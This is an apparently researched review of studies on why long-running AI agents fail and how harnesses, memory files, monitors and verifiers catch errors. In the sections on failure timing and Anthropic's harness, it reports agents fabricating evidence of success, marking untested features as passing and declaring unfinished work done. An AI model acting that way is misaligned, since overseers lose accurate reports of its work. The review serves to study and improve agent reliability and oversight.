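For each run, Claude also listed the controls that could have detected the error and acted on it, and chose the most direct one. The table shows the main results.

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
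| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |
| Checkpoints | 1% | 0 runs |

These figures are judgements about what a control would have done, as Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with one in place. The 74% for an independent judge depends on the judge finding the relevant evidence in a long record and interpreting it correctly, and the agents in these runs often failed to do either with the same evidence.

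Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, yet it listed checkpoints as a suitable control in only one. This is probably because a checkpoint can't detect an error, so something else has to trigger the restoration. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

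The tasks were questions and programming problems in sandboxes, and no run changed a shared or outside system. These figures might therefore understate how much an approval gate before a payment matters in a real shop.

### Runs that the harness ended

Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 Who&When trajectories for the content-filter crash mentioned earlier. It appeared in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness supplied its own answer after the crash. This result comes from a plain text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

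The human labels in Who&When don't record this harness failure. They attribute the failure to the orchestrator in four of the 25 runs and to another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21. The web surfer may well have made a mistake earlier in the run. But the labels imply that correcting that mistake would have made the run succeed, and the filter could have ended the corrected run too. Researchers who test a diagnostic tool against these labels will count the tool as correct when it attributes the failure to an agent, even though the harness produced the answer.

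### When errors begin and when they show

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a larger sample, of coding agents, with human-checked labels. It covers 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, with seven models in three harnesses. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. For each failure, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent did not recover, and the first visible sign of trouble.

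In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, the agent was committed to building the site in the wrong directory, and it wrote every page there. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to add its work to the repository but wasn't in one.

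Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps, with the decisive error at a median of step 7, the point of no return at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. Subtracting these medians doesn't give the typical gap within a run. The median gap between the error and the point of no return was one step, although their medians are about five steps apart. In 39% of failures there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error. Zhao and colleagues' estimate that errors stay hidden for about ten steps was calculated by subtracting medians, and it leaves out failures that never showed a visible sign.

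In 58% of the decisive errors, the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted available information, most often by acting on an assumption it hadn't checked. In 24%, it lacked knowledge the task required. In another 9%, it chose a reasonable strategy but failed to carry it out correctly, which is the closest match to an execution failure. Most of the rest came from obstacles in the environment.

Two people checked every label on the failed runs and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 for the causes and at least 0.94 for the three steps. But both worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised their agreement. The study also can't show how common harness failures are, because Zhao and colleagues excluded the 1,197 runs, out of 5,040 planned, that ended abnormally, mainly because of infrastructure or harness problems.

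Unlike the 95-run study, this one includes successful runs, and 71% of those recovered from at least one error. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successes and failures (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successes, compared with 37% of the failures before the point of no return. Part of this difference comes from the method, because a failed run often had only a step or two in which a response could count.

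Agents in this study fabricated evidence of success in 26% of the failed runs, and in 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after the point of no return. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that fabrication was often where the failure began. The tasks may explain the difference, since a research agent can go wrong by inventing a fact, while a coding agent more often claims a success it couldn't achieve.

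Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could catch a failure during the run. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the early part of each of 600 runs and asked whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of failures when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return. This monitor is similar to the independent judge that Claude estimated could reach 74% of errors, but its measured performance was much lower.

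### First errors and the errors that follow

Counting every mistake in a run gives different results from counting only the first. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs on software repair, command-line tasks and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run, and a model then sorted 6,967 mistakes by type.

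Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. Many faulty actions therefore resulted from an earlier wrong belief or plan, and a designer who counted every mistake would overestimate how often execution errors start a failure. The categories are approximate. Two model judges agreed on them only moderately well (a kappa of 0.66), and the faulty actions include some bad decisions, such as picking the wrong tool.

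Mistakes also came in clusters. In software repair, 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. On command-line tasks the figures were 5% and 58%. This fits the running-total experiments, in which earlier errors caused later ones, but it is weaker evidence of causation because hard tasks produce many mistakes whether or not one leads to another.

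How early the first error occurs depends on the kind of task. Rahman and colleagues released a subset of these runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. In its failed command-line runs, the median first mistake was at step 7, and the median run had 24 steps. That is close to the result from Zhao and colleagues, although both studies took many runs from the same public collection. In software repair, the median first mistake was at step 14, and the median failed run had 23 steps.

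Some failures may have no origin step. In 43% of the failed runs, annotators found no single mistake that decided the outcome. Rahman and colleagues say that failure built up gradually in these runs. But they count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, so an agent that lacked necessary information could also fail without making a mistake. The annotators may also have missed some mistakes.

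### Asking a model to find the error

Reading trajectories takes a long time. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on its 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work.

Who&When asks for the decisive step, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues define by a thought experiment. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a failed run τ, let τ(t) be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to be correct. The decisive step is the earliest t for which

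Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0.

The experts estimated this from the records without repeating the runs. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave the same task to language models, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the longer Magentic-One runs, no method found the right step more than 9% of the time.

Some of these low scores may reflect poor labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own mistake, so no single step was the obvious choice. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

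Who&When's records were also incomplete, because they included what each agent produced but not everything it had read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) collected 220 failures with full inputs, settings and tool records. Its main method found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3% when it had all of this information, compared with 54% and 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. Failures are therefore easier to trace if the harness saves the exact context for every model call.

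The models were worst at finding early errors. In Magentic-One runs, they found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of the run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Most of the failure origins that Wang and colleagues recorded came early, so a tool of this kind would miss many of them.

The accuracy figures from Who&When and from Chen and colleagues measure slightly different things. Suppose the shop's agent decides at step 3 to refund the whole order, a reviewing model approves this at step 5, and the agent pays at step 6. Who&When would call step 3 the decisive step, because a correct decision there would have led to a correct refund. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, which would be step 5, because the reviewer was supposed to catch the mistake. Step 3 is the more useful answer for someone improving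 the agent, but someone improving the reviewer would want to know about step 5.

Newer models still often fail to find the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the TRAVERSE runs. The best score was 26.8% on software repair and 32.3% on command-line tasks. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best scores to 49% and 54%, so the models often found roughly the right place.

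A low score can also mean that the model didn't notice the failure. Claude Opus 4.6 reported a mistake in only 32% of failed software-repair runs. When it did report one, it chose the right step about 23% of the time, so it found the exact step in 7% of all the failures. GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in 82% of these failures, but about two in five of all the runs it flagged were correct.

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, on the human labels, and report that it locates mistakes better than the much larger judges. They then used it to pick the best of several runs of the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Scout's picks succeeded on 90.2% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on 84.3%, a difference of about five tasks out of 89. Scout ranked the runs by how likely each was to be correct as a whole, so the test supports using it to choose between finished runs but doesn't show that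 locating the first mistake helps an agent fix it.

### Editing a step and running it again

A label for the decisive step is a prediction that the run would have succeeded if that step had been different. Researchers can test the prediction by restoring the run to that point, correcting the step and letting the agent continue. The effect of the step is

P(success | same history, corrected step) − P(success | same history, original step).

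Suppose we suspect the step at which the shop's agent decided to refund the whole order. We replay the run up to that point, replace the decision with "refund only the mug", and let the agent continue ten times. It succeeds eight times. We then do the same with the original decision, and it succeeds once, because it notices the mistake before paying. Correcting the decision therefore raises the estimated success rate by 70 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than an annotator's label because we observe what the agent does after the change instead of imagining it.

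Ma and colleagues built a debugging tool, DoVer, on this idea. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, asks a model to guess which step in each one caused the failure, edits the plan or an instruction at that step, and reruns from there. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the model's guesses. Ma and colleagues also found that different edits could each repair the same run, so several steps in a failed run may pass the test for a decisive step.

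A single success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit fixed the error, because agents vary from run to run. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on 536 failures from three multi-agent systems. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, a complete rerun reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time. A debugging method that reruns the whole task might therefore avoid the failure by luck.

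To prevent this, Luan and colleagues record the result of every model and tool call. Their system replays those results up to a chosen step, checks that each request matches the record, and then lets the agents continue live. Replaying runs without any edit reproduced the original failure 81% of the time. They then tested edits that showed the agents evidence of the problem, for example by pointing out a constraint they had broken and asking for an action that respected it. One such edit repaired 20% of the failures. Methods that restarted the whole task repaired at most 7%, even with up to three attempts.

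Luck probably explains little of that 20%, because restarting rarely led to success. About a third of the complete reruns avoided the original failure, but most of those must have failed in some other way. However, the edits both corrected a step and gave the agents a hint, and the same hint might have helped at a different step. The result is therefore better evidence that targeted advice works than that the chosen step caused the failure. Giving the hint at other steps too would show whether the choice of step mattered.

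A failed repair is also hard to interpret, because the edit may have been poor or the agent may have made a new mistake afterwards. In 34 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a second, independent error contributed to the failure, so correcting only the first might not have been enough.

Reruns improved automated attribution only slightly. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun the system to test its hypotheses, its accuracy in identifying the decisive step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct identifications in 220 runs.

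These experiments also need an environment that researchers can reset. They can reuse recorded results for the tool calls before the edit, but the calls after it actually run, including any that make payments.

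## Memory, progress files and context resets

An agent can make a mistake on a long job because information it once had is no longer in its context. A run of several hours can produce far more text than the context window holds.

Anthropic reports that all models recall information less accurately as their context grows, even when the text fits in the context window. This effect is called context rot, and the decline is gentler in some models. A harness that keeps as much history as possible may therefore make the important parts harder for the model to use.

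Suppose the shop's agent works through 400 refund requests in one night. At request 30, it sends £18 for the broken mug, and the payment service replies that the payment is pending. By request 200, the harness has dropped that reply to make room in the context window. When the customer writes again to ask where her money is, the order record doesn't show the refund yet, and this harness failure leads the agent to pay her a second time.

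### Summarising the history or starting afresh

One remedy is compaction. When the context is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the same session continues. The model that writes the summary has to predict which details will matter later. To prevent the double payment, the summary would need a detail such as "refund on order 4417 sent, still pending", not just "Requests 1 to 150 handled".

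Another remedy is a context reset, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a new session. The agent then learns about the earlier work from files. The main one is usually a progress file, a log of what the agent has done and what remains. The new session starts with a short context, but the agent has only what it recorded in the previous session and what it can work out from the project itself.

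Harnesses also use feature lists and scratchpads. A feature list divides the job into items and records whether each one works. A scratchpad holds notes that the agent adds during the run, and the harness shows them to the model on every turn. The notes can supplement the full history instead of replacing it.

### Anthropic's harness for work across many sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness that combines a progress file with a feature list. Anthropic designed it after running Claude in a loop with only a brief request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai chat website. In those runs, even Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a production-quality app with a harness that summarised old material.

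The agent, Claude, often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through. The next session found unexplained, half-built features and had to guess what had happened before it could get the basic app working again. Later in a project, a new session would sometimes see that much of the app existed and declare the job finished. Claude also marked features as complete without testing them properly. The guessing resulted from lost information, but attempting too much, stopping early and testing inadequately were bad decisions.

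In Anthropic's design, the first session prepares the project. It expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and writes a script that starts the app. It also creates the progress file and a Git repository, which records each saved change to the code so that later sessions can undo it. Each later session then follows a routine:

1. Check which directory it is in.
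2. Read the progress file and the recent Git history.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important unfinished feature.
4. Start the app and test that its basic functions still work.
5. Build that one feature and test it in a browser as a user would.
6. Mark the feature as passing, save the changes to Git and update the progress file.

A simple check like the first step could have kept the GPT-5 run from building a website in the wrong directory. Anthropic calls the two kinds of session an initializer agent and a coding agent, but they share the same tools and system prompt and differ only in their opening request.

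Each entry in the feature list describes a behaviour, such as a button that opens a new chat, and includes steps for testing it and a field that records whether it passes. The prompt tells Claude to change only that field. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite it than a plain text document. According to an account of a talk on this design (AI Engineer, 2026), the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. The harness could reject any change outside the pass field, but Anthropic's version relies on Claude to follow the prompt.

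Anthropic offers little evidence of how well the harness works. Its post describes the failures and remedies and links to sample code, but doesn't give the number of runs or a success rate. Anthropic credits browser testing with a dramatic improvement but gives no figure. The post also has no comparison with any part removed, so we can't tell how much the progress file, the feature list and the tests each contributed. Anthropic calls steady progress across context windows an open problem, although VentureBeat reported that the company believed it had solved agent memory. Anthropic had optimised the design for web apps, and it didn't know whether several specialised agents would do better than one.

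In a later post on harness design, Anthropic gives another reason for the resets. The November harness used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behaviour Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Summarising earlier context didn't fix this, because the same session continued with a shorter history. Resets did fix it, but they made the harness more complicated and slower, and used more tokens.

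Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this. Anthropic's engineer removed the resets and let the agents, now a planner, a generator and an evaluator, run in one continuous session with automatic summaries. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the resets as an example of a harness part that can become unnecessary when the model improves. These are Anthropic's observations of its own models, and it gives no success rates for summarising versus restarting with the same model.

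When a job involves trial and error, a progress file is also useful as a record of what failed. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends recording the current status, completed tasks, test results, known limitations and failed approaches. It describes the failed approaches as the most important, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. For example, an entry might record that one method for solving an equation was unsuitable and that the agent had switched to another.

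Claude Opus 4.6 used a progress file while writing software that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. After a few days and several restarts, the software's results came within 1% of those from CLASS, an established program. But Claude could also test its work against CLASS throughout, so this single example doesn't show how much the file helped.

### A scratchpad tested on 396 tasks

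Khanal and colleagues compared agents with and without a scratchpad on a much larger scale. They wrote 396 tasks and grouped them into four bands by how long a person would need to complete them. Each band has 33 tasks in each of three areas: software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

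Each run's score is the weighted share of subtasks the agent completed. In one task, the agent must fix a program that sends too many database queries. Finding the cause earns 0.25, reducing the queries earns 0.35, and preserving the data and passing the tests earn 0.20 each. The table shows average scores in the plain harness, a ReAct loop.

| Area | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
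| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

As tasks got longer, software scores halved but document scores barely changed. One likely reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the agent can read whole files at once and write the result in one go. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25 calls.

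The models also split into two groups on software tasks longer than 30 minutes. Five fully solved between 70% and 82% of these tasks, and the other five solved 21% or fewer. The low software average therefore comes mostly from the weak models, and the best ones performed fairly well on long tasks.

The second harness added a scratchpad to the same loop. The agent could call a tool to save a note, and the harness included all the notes in the model's instructions on every later turn. The next table gives average scores on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

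| Model | Plain loop | With scratchpad | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
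| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

No model improved, and the average change was about −0.05. Khanal and colleagues give no margins of error, and the smallest differences could easily be chance. The losses for Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small are harder to dismiss as chance. The paper also labels changes inconsistently, calling −0.03 neutral for DeepSeek V3 but harmful for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B.

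Khanal and colleagues blame the overhead of keeping notes. Saving a note takes a step, and the model must reread every saved note on each later turn. Suppose an agent saves a 100-token note on every third step of a 60-step run. It uses 20 of its 60 steps to save notes, and rereading them adds 57,000 tokens to the model's input over the run. In a run half as long, the notes would add about 13,500 tokens, so the added input grows much faster than the length of the run. In an earlier analysis of shorter tasks, two of the Llama models gained slightly from the scratchpad, which is consistent with an overhead that grows with task length.

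Each run had a step limit, so the steps used to save notes could determine whether the agent finished a task. The researchers estimated that the longest tasks needed up to about 60 steps, and the paper gives the limit as 50 steps in one place and 70 in another. With a limit of 70, the agent could save about ten notes before it risked running out of steps. With a limit of 50, it could not have finished some tasks even without saving notes.

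Khanal and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they could have by giving the agents extra steps for saving notes or by having the harness write the notes. They also suggest that the scratchpad mainly hurts models of middling ability, which can use it but can't make up for the overhead it adds. But Kimi K2.5 lost the most, and it is one of the three strongest models elsewhere in the paper.

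The experiment provides little evidence about other kinds of memory, because most notes in the scratchpad would have repeated something the model could still see. The model received the conversation history on every turn, and the paper describes no step at which the harness summarised or dropped it. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, preserving the model's reasoning helped because the official harness had been discarding it. A fairer test of notes would shorten the history in both harnesses and provide the scratchpad in only one.

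Khanal and colleagues mainly recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on the shortest. But the whole job succeeds only if every part does. With three independent parts, the probability of success is 0.929³, or 80%, so splitting would gain almost nothing. For Qwen3 30B, four parts would give 0.758⁴, or 33%, compared with the 34% it already achieves.

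Splitting helps much more if the harness can tell which parts failed and repeat them. With a perfect check and one independent retry, each of DeepSeek's three parts would succeed 99.5% of the time and the whole job about 98.5% of the time. Real retries often repeat the same mistake, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, the calculation shows why Anthropic's feature list needs to mark which features pass as well as divide the work into features.

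Khanal and colleagues also propose a signal for when to reset the context. They use entropy to measure how varied the agent's last five tool calls are, and call a high and rising value a "meltdown". By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although these were two of the best models.

The threshold of 1.711 bits may explain that result, because five calls can exceed it only if they include at least four different tools. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests has used four. The measure could flag this ordinary productive work and miss an agent stuck on one tool, whose entropy would be zero. Khanal and colleagues have not yet checked the measure against runs labelled by people, and they didn't test whether a reset helps when the threshold is crossed.

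### Twelve hours with and without earlier work

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, tests whether an agent benefits from what it accumulates during a much longer run. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects and mathematical proofs, and each lets an agent work for at least 12 hours. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task.

The agent works in one isolated environment and can submit its results to a judge in another. The judge runs hidden tests or applies private criteria, and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis, depending on the task. The agent can then use this feedback to revise its work. Its score at any time is its best result so far.

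An agent's best score can rise over repeated attempts through luck alone. To separate learning from luck, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, and the harness deleted everything between them and kept only the best score. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 out of 100, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

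This is good evidence that earlier work helps, but it doesn't measure the value of memory on its own. The restarted agent lost its code and data as well as its notes, and two hours may be too short to build some of the solutions. A context reset of the kind Anthropic used would have kept the files. Comparing that kind of reset with a continuous session would require runs in which the harness clears the context every two hours but keeps the workspace. Scoring by the best result so far also hides any damage the agent does late in a run, when a cluttered context would be most likely to cause mistakes.

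In another comparison, which tests summarising more directly, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context of either 200,000 or one million tokens. In both setups, the model could keep notes and other files in the workspace and the harness summarised old material, but the smaller context filled up sooner. The larger context led by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. At least for this model, files and summaries therefore didn't fully replace the original text, and keeping more of that text helped more than any context rot hurt.

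The gap between the two agents didn't widen as the run went on. If each new summary lost something important, we might expect the agent with the smaller context to fall further behind. That agent may have saved the most useful facts in its files, or the other agent may have had less room left to improve.

Improvement also slowed across the full set of 134 tasks, where Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 50.9 after ten and 51.3 after twelve. A harness that only keeps an agent working is therefore likely to produce smaller gains with each extra hour.

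Agents also improve unevenly, which averages don't show. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves from raw detector data. It made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Between the fourth and fifth hours, the judge's feedback showed that the weakest part was the agent's estimate of how fast the two black holes moved and how far apart they were. The agent concentrated on that part and raised its score there from 64 to 89 in 17 submissions. The overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the run.

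The agent needed both the feedback and a record of what it had already tried. But ByteDance Seed found that even with this information, weaker agents often kept exploring a direction after the feedback had ruled it out, or combined unrelated changes and so couldn't tell which one had helped.

### Lost information and bad choices

Summaries, progress files and scratchpads can prevent a failure only if missing information would have caused it. How often missing information causes failures depends on the model and the harness. In the HORIZON runs, memory limits were a fairly common cause of failure for GPT-5-mini but a rare one for Claude Sonnet 4. In most of the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, at least one agent had evidence of the error but no agent acted on it, so better notes would probably not have helped.

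Notes can also preserve a bad decision. If the shop's agent misreads the refund policy and writes "refund the whole order if one item is broken" in its progress file, every later session may overpay. A reset makes the mistake harder to notice, because the new session has the agent's rule but not the policy it came from. If the agent recorded the source of each note, a later session could check the note against it. The annotations of those 95 runs list recording the source as the most direct control more often than any other.

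Resets can still improve an agent's choices. They stopped Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, even though it had lost no information. They may also help when a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely, as in the running-total experiments, where dropping old turns improved one model's accuracy. This works only if the notes don't carry the mistakes into the new context.

A feature list affects the agent's choices more directly. It gives the agent one small job at a time and shows unfinished work to a session that might otherwise declare success. Anthropic also recommends the Ralph loop for models that do part of a task and then find an excuse to stop. Each time the agent stops, the harness sends it back to work with a prompt asking whether it has really finished. In Anthropic's example, the loop runs for up to 20 rounds or until the agent replies "DONE". But the agent decides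 when to reply, so it can say "DONE" when the task is unfinished. A feature list has the same weakness if the agent decides which features pass.

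## Checking the work: tests, judges and completion checks

An agent can declare unfinished work complete, so many harnesses pass its work to a verifier. How much the verifier helps depends on the evidence it receives and on what the harness does when the work fails.

### Withholding a result or sending it back

Some harnesses only accept or withhold a finished result. Others return the work to the agent with a description of the fault and let it try again.

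Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 refund requests and gets 60 right. A verifier rejects 30 of the 40 wrong results and, by mistake, 6 of the right ones. If the harness only withholds what the verifier rejects, 54 right results and 10 wrong ones go out. The accepted results are 84% correct, but only 54 customers get a correct result, down from 60. Now suppose the harness sends the 36 rejected results back to the agent, which repairs 20 of the wrong ones and spoils 2 of the right ones. Then 78 customers get a correct result. Repair can therefore raise the success rate, which withholding can't, but the agent may also spoil results that were already right.

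Rejecting the agent's final report may also come too late. If the agent has already paid the customer £78, that won't recover the money, and only a check before the payment could have stopped it.

Verifiers also differ in what they see:

- Tests run the work and compare the outcome with an expected one. They give the same verdict every time, but they cover only what their author thought to test.
- A check of the environment's state looks at what the agent changed, such as the payment record or the files on disk.
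- A check of the agent's own account reads its messages or its final report.

If the agent sends 18p and tells the customer she has received £18, a verifier that reads only the conversation cannot detect the error. One that reads the payment record can catch this execution failure by comparing the payment with the amount the agent intended. The £78 refund is a decision failure and is harder to catch, because the payment matches the agent's intention. To detect it, the verifier has to work out the right amount from the policy and the order.

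### A verifier that could only withhold results

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a withholding verifier on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. They ran six models on 16 tasks in seven versions of a harness, up to three times each. They used the benchmark's scorer, which the agent never sees, to check whether each result was correct.

The verifier was a second call to the same model that had done the work. It read at most the last eight messages of the conversation, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the shop's database. It ran after the task was over, so it could not change whether the result was correct.

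| Harness | Runs | Correct | False passes | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 235 | 37.9% | 58.3% | 1.4¢ |
| Prewritten plan | 237 | 48.1% | 50.2% | 1.4¢ |
| Shuffled text instead of a plan | 235 | 38.3% | 59.6% | 1.4¢ |
| Evaluation with repair | 235 | 36.2% | 57.0% | 2.7¢ |
| Rules for choosing and ordering tools | 234 | 41.9% | 56.8% | 1.5¢ |
| Final verifier | 229 | 40.2% | 21.0% | 1.6¢ |
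| Plan, repair, memory, tool rules and verifier | 142 | 35.9% | 18.3% | 7.4¢ |

In the 229 runs with the final verifier, 92 results were correct and 137 were wrong. The verifier rejected 83 of the wrong results (61%) and 16 of the correct ones (17%). Of the 130 results it did not reject, 76 (58%) were correct, compared with 40% of all 229. In six of the 54 wrong runs that remained, the agent had never claimed to be finished. Excluding those six leaves 124 accepted results, of which 61% were correct.

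The improvement came entirely from discarding results. The verifier did not fix any tasks, and the number of correct results that reached the customer fell from 92 to 76.

The false-pass rate of 21% is a share of all runs, including those the verifier rejected. Of the 124 results it accepted, 48 (39%) were wrong, so someone who relies on an accepted result faces a higher risk. If the harness had ignored the verifier, the same runs would have had 131 false passes, a rate of 57.2%. The minimal harness had a rate of 58.3%, so the verifier's rejections account for about 36 of the 37 percentage points between the two harnesses, and differences between the runs account for the remaining point.

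The overall figures hide large differences between models. The rates that Zhang, Xu and Chen report for each model imply these counts.

| Model | Correct results | Wrong results | Wrong results rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 18 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 | 16 | 6 |
| GLM-4 Air | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| GLM-4 Flash | 4 | 44 | 29 |
| Qwen Turbo | 4 | 29 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku | 4 | 6 | 6 |

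For the two DeepSeek models, which did the tasks best, the verifier caught only 8 of 34 wrong results. Most of the results it rejected came from three models that were nearly always wrong or had few runs. Those three produced only 12 correct results, so a verifier that rejected almost all their results would have scored about as well. The 61% figure doesn't reliably indicate how well such a verifier would work with a capable agent.

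In a smaller test on airline tasks, the verifier caught a similar share of wrong results (25 of 41) but also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones. Only 38% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 29% of all runs.

### Testing the plan against shuffled text

A supplied plan both guides the agent and lengthens its context. To separate these effects, Zhang, Xu and Chen compared prewritten plans with an equal number of words from the shop's policy in random order, with the same label around both texts. They used a separate set of runs with 24 tasks for this comparison. The main analysis paired 265 runs by four models on the 23 tasks that required changing the shop's records.

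The real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36), or 19 more successes in 265 pairs. The shuffled text did about as well as no added text, so the plans' advantage probably didn't come from the shuffled text confusing the agents.

The evidence for the gain is moderate. The 90% interval excludes zero, but a conventional 95% interval would just about reach it. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo each gained about 13 points, Doubao gained 4 and Kimi lost 1. Removing either of the first two models makes even the 90% interval include zero. The researchers left out a fifth model because it never succeeded without a plan. It didn't succeed with one either, so including it would lower the average gain to about 6.5 points.

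The plans helped more on complicated tasks (13 points) than on simple ones (2 points). But someone wrote them by hand for each task, and there is no record of what that person knew when writing them. If that person had seen the solutions, the plans may have contained information that no planner could have had in advance. Three of the four models did worse with their own plans than with the handwritten ones, though the differences were uncertain.

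The four models failed in 56% of runs even when they had a prewritten plan. The plans only listed subgoals in order, so the agents still had to choose the details and carry them out.

### What a check is worth

Planning raises the number of correct results, while a final verifier reduces the number of wrong results that people rely on. To compare them, Zhang, Xu and Chen convert both into money. The net value of adding a part to the minimal harness is

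NV = V × ΔP + L × ΔF − ΔC,

where ΔP is the rise in the probability of a correct result, ΔF is the fall in the probability of a false pass, and ΔC is the extra cost of running the models. V is the value of a correct result and L is the loss from a false pass.

On tasks that change an order or account, the plan had a ΔP of 0.190, a ΔF of 0.168 and a ΔC of 0.4 cents. The verifier's figures were 0.066, 0.484 and 0.8 cents. If a correct result is worth $5 to the shop and a false pass costs it $20, the value per run is $5 × ΔP + $20 × ΔF − ΔC, which is about $4.30 for the plan and $10.00 for the verifier. If a false pass costs only $1, the plan is worth about $1.11 per run and the verifier about $0.80.

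The verifier ran after the result was settled, so it can't have caused its ΔP of 0.066. If we set that ΔP to zero, the verifier becomes the better choice when the harm from a false pass is more than about 60% of the value of a correct result.

The full harness avoided about as many false passes as the verifier alone (50 points compared with 48), but it added 12 times as much cost and had a slightly lower success rate. It also had the fewest runs, so its figures are less certain.

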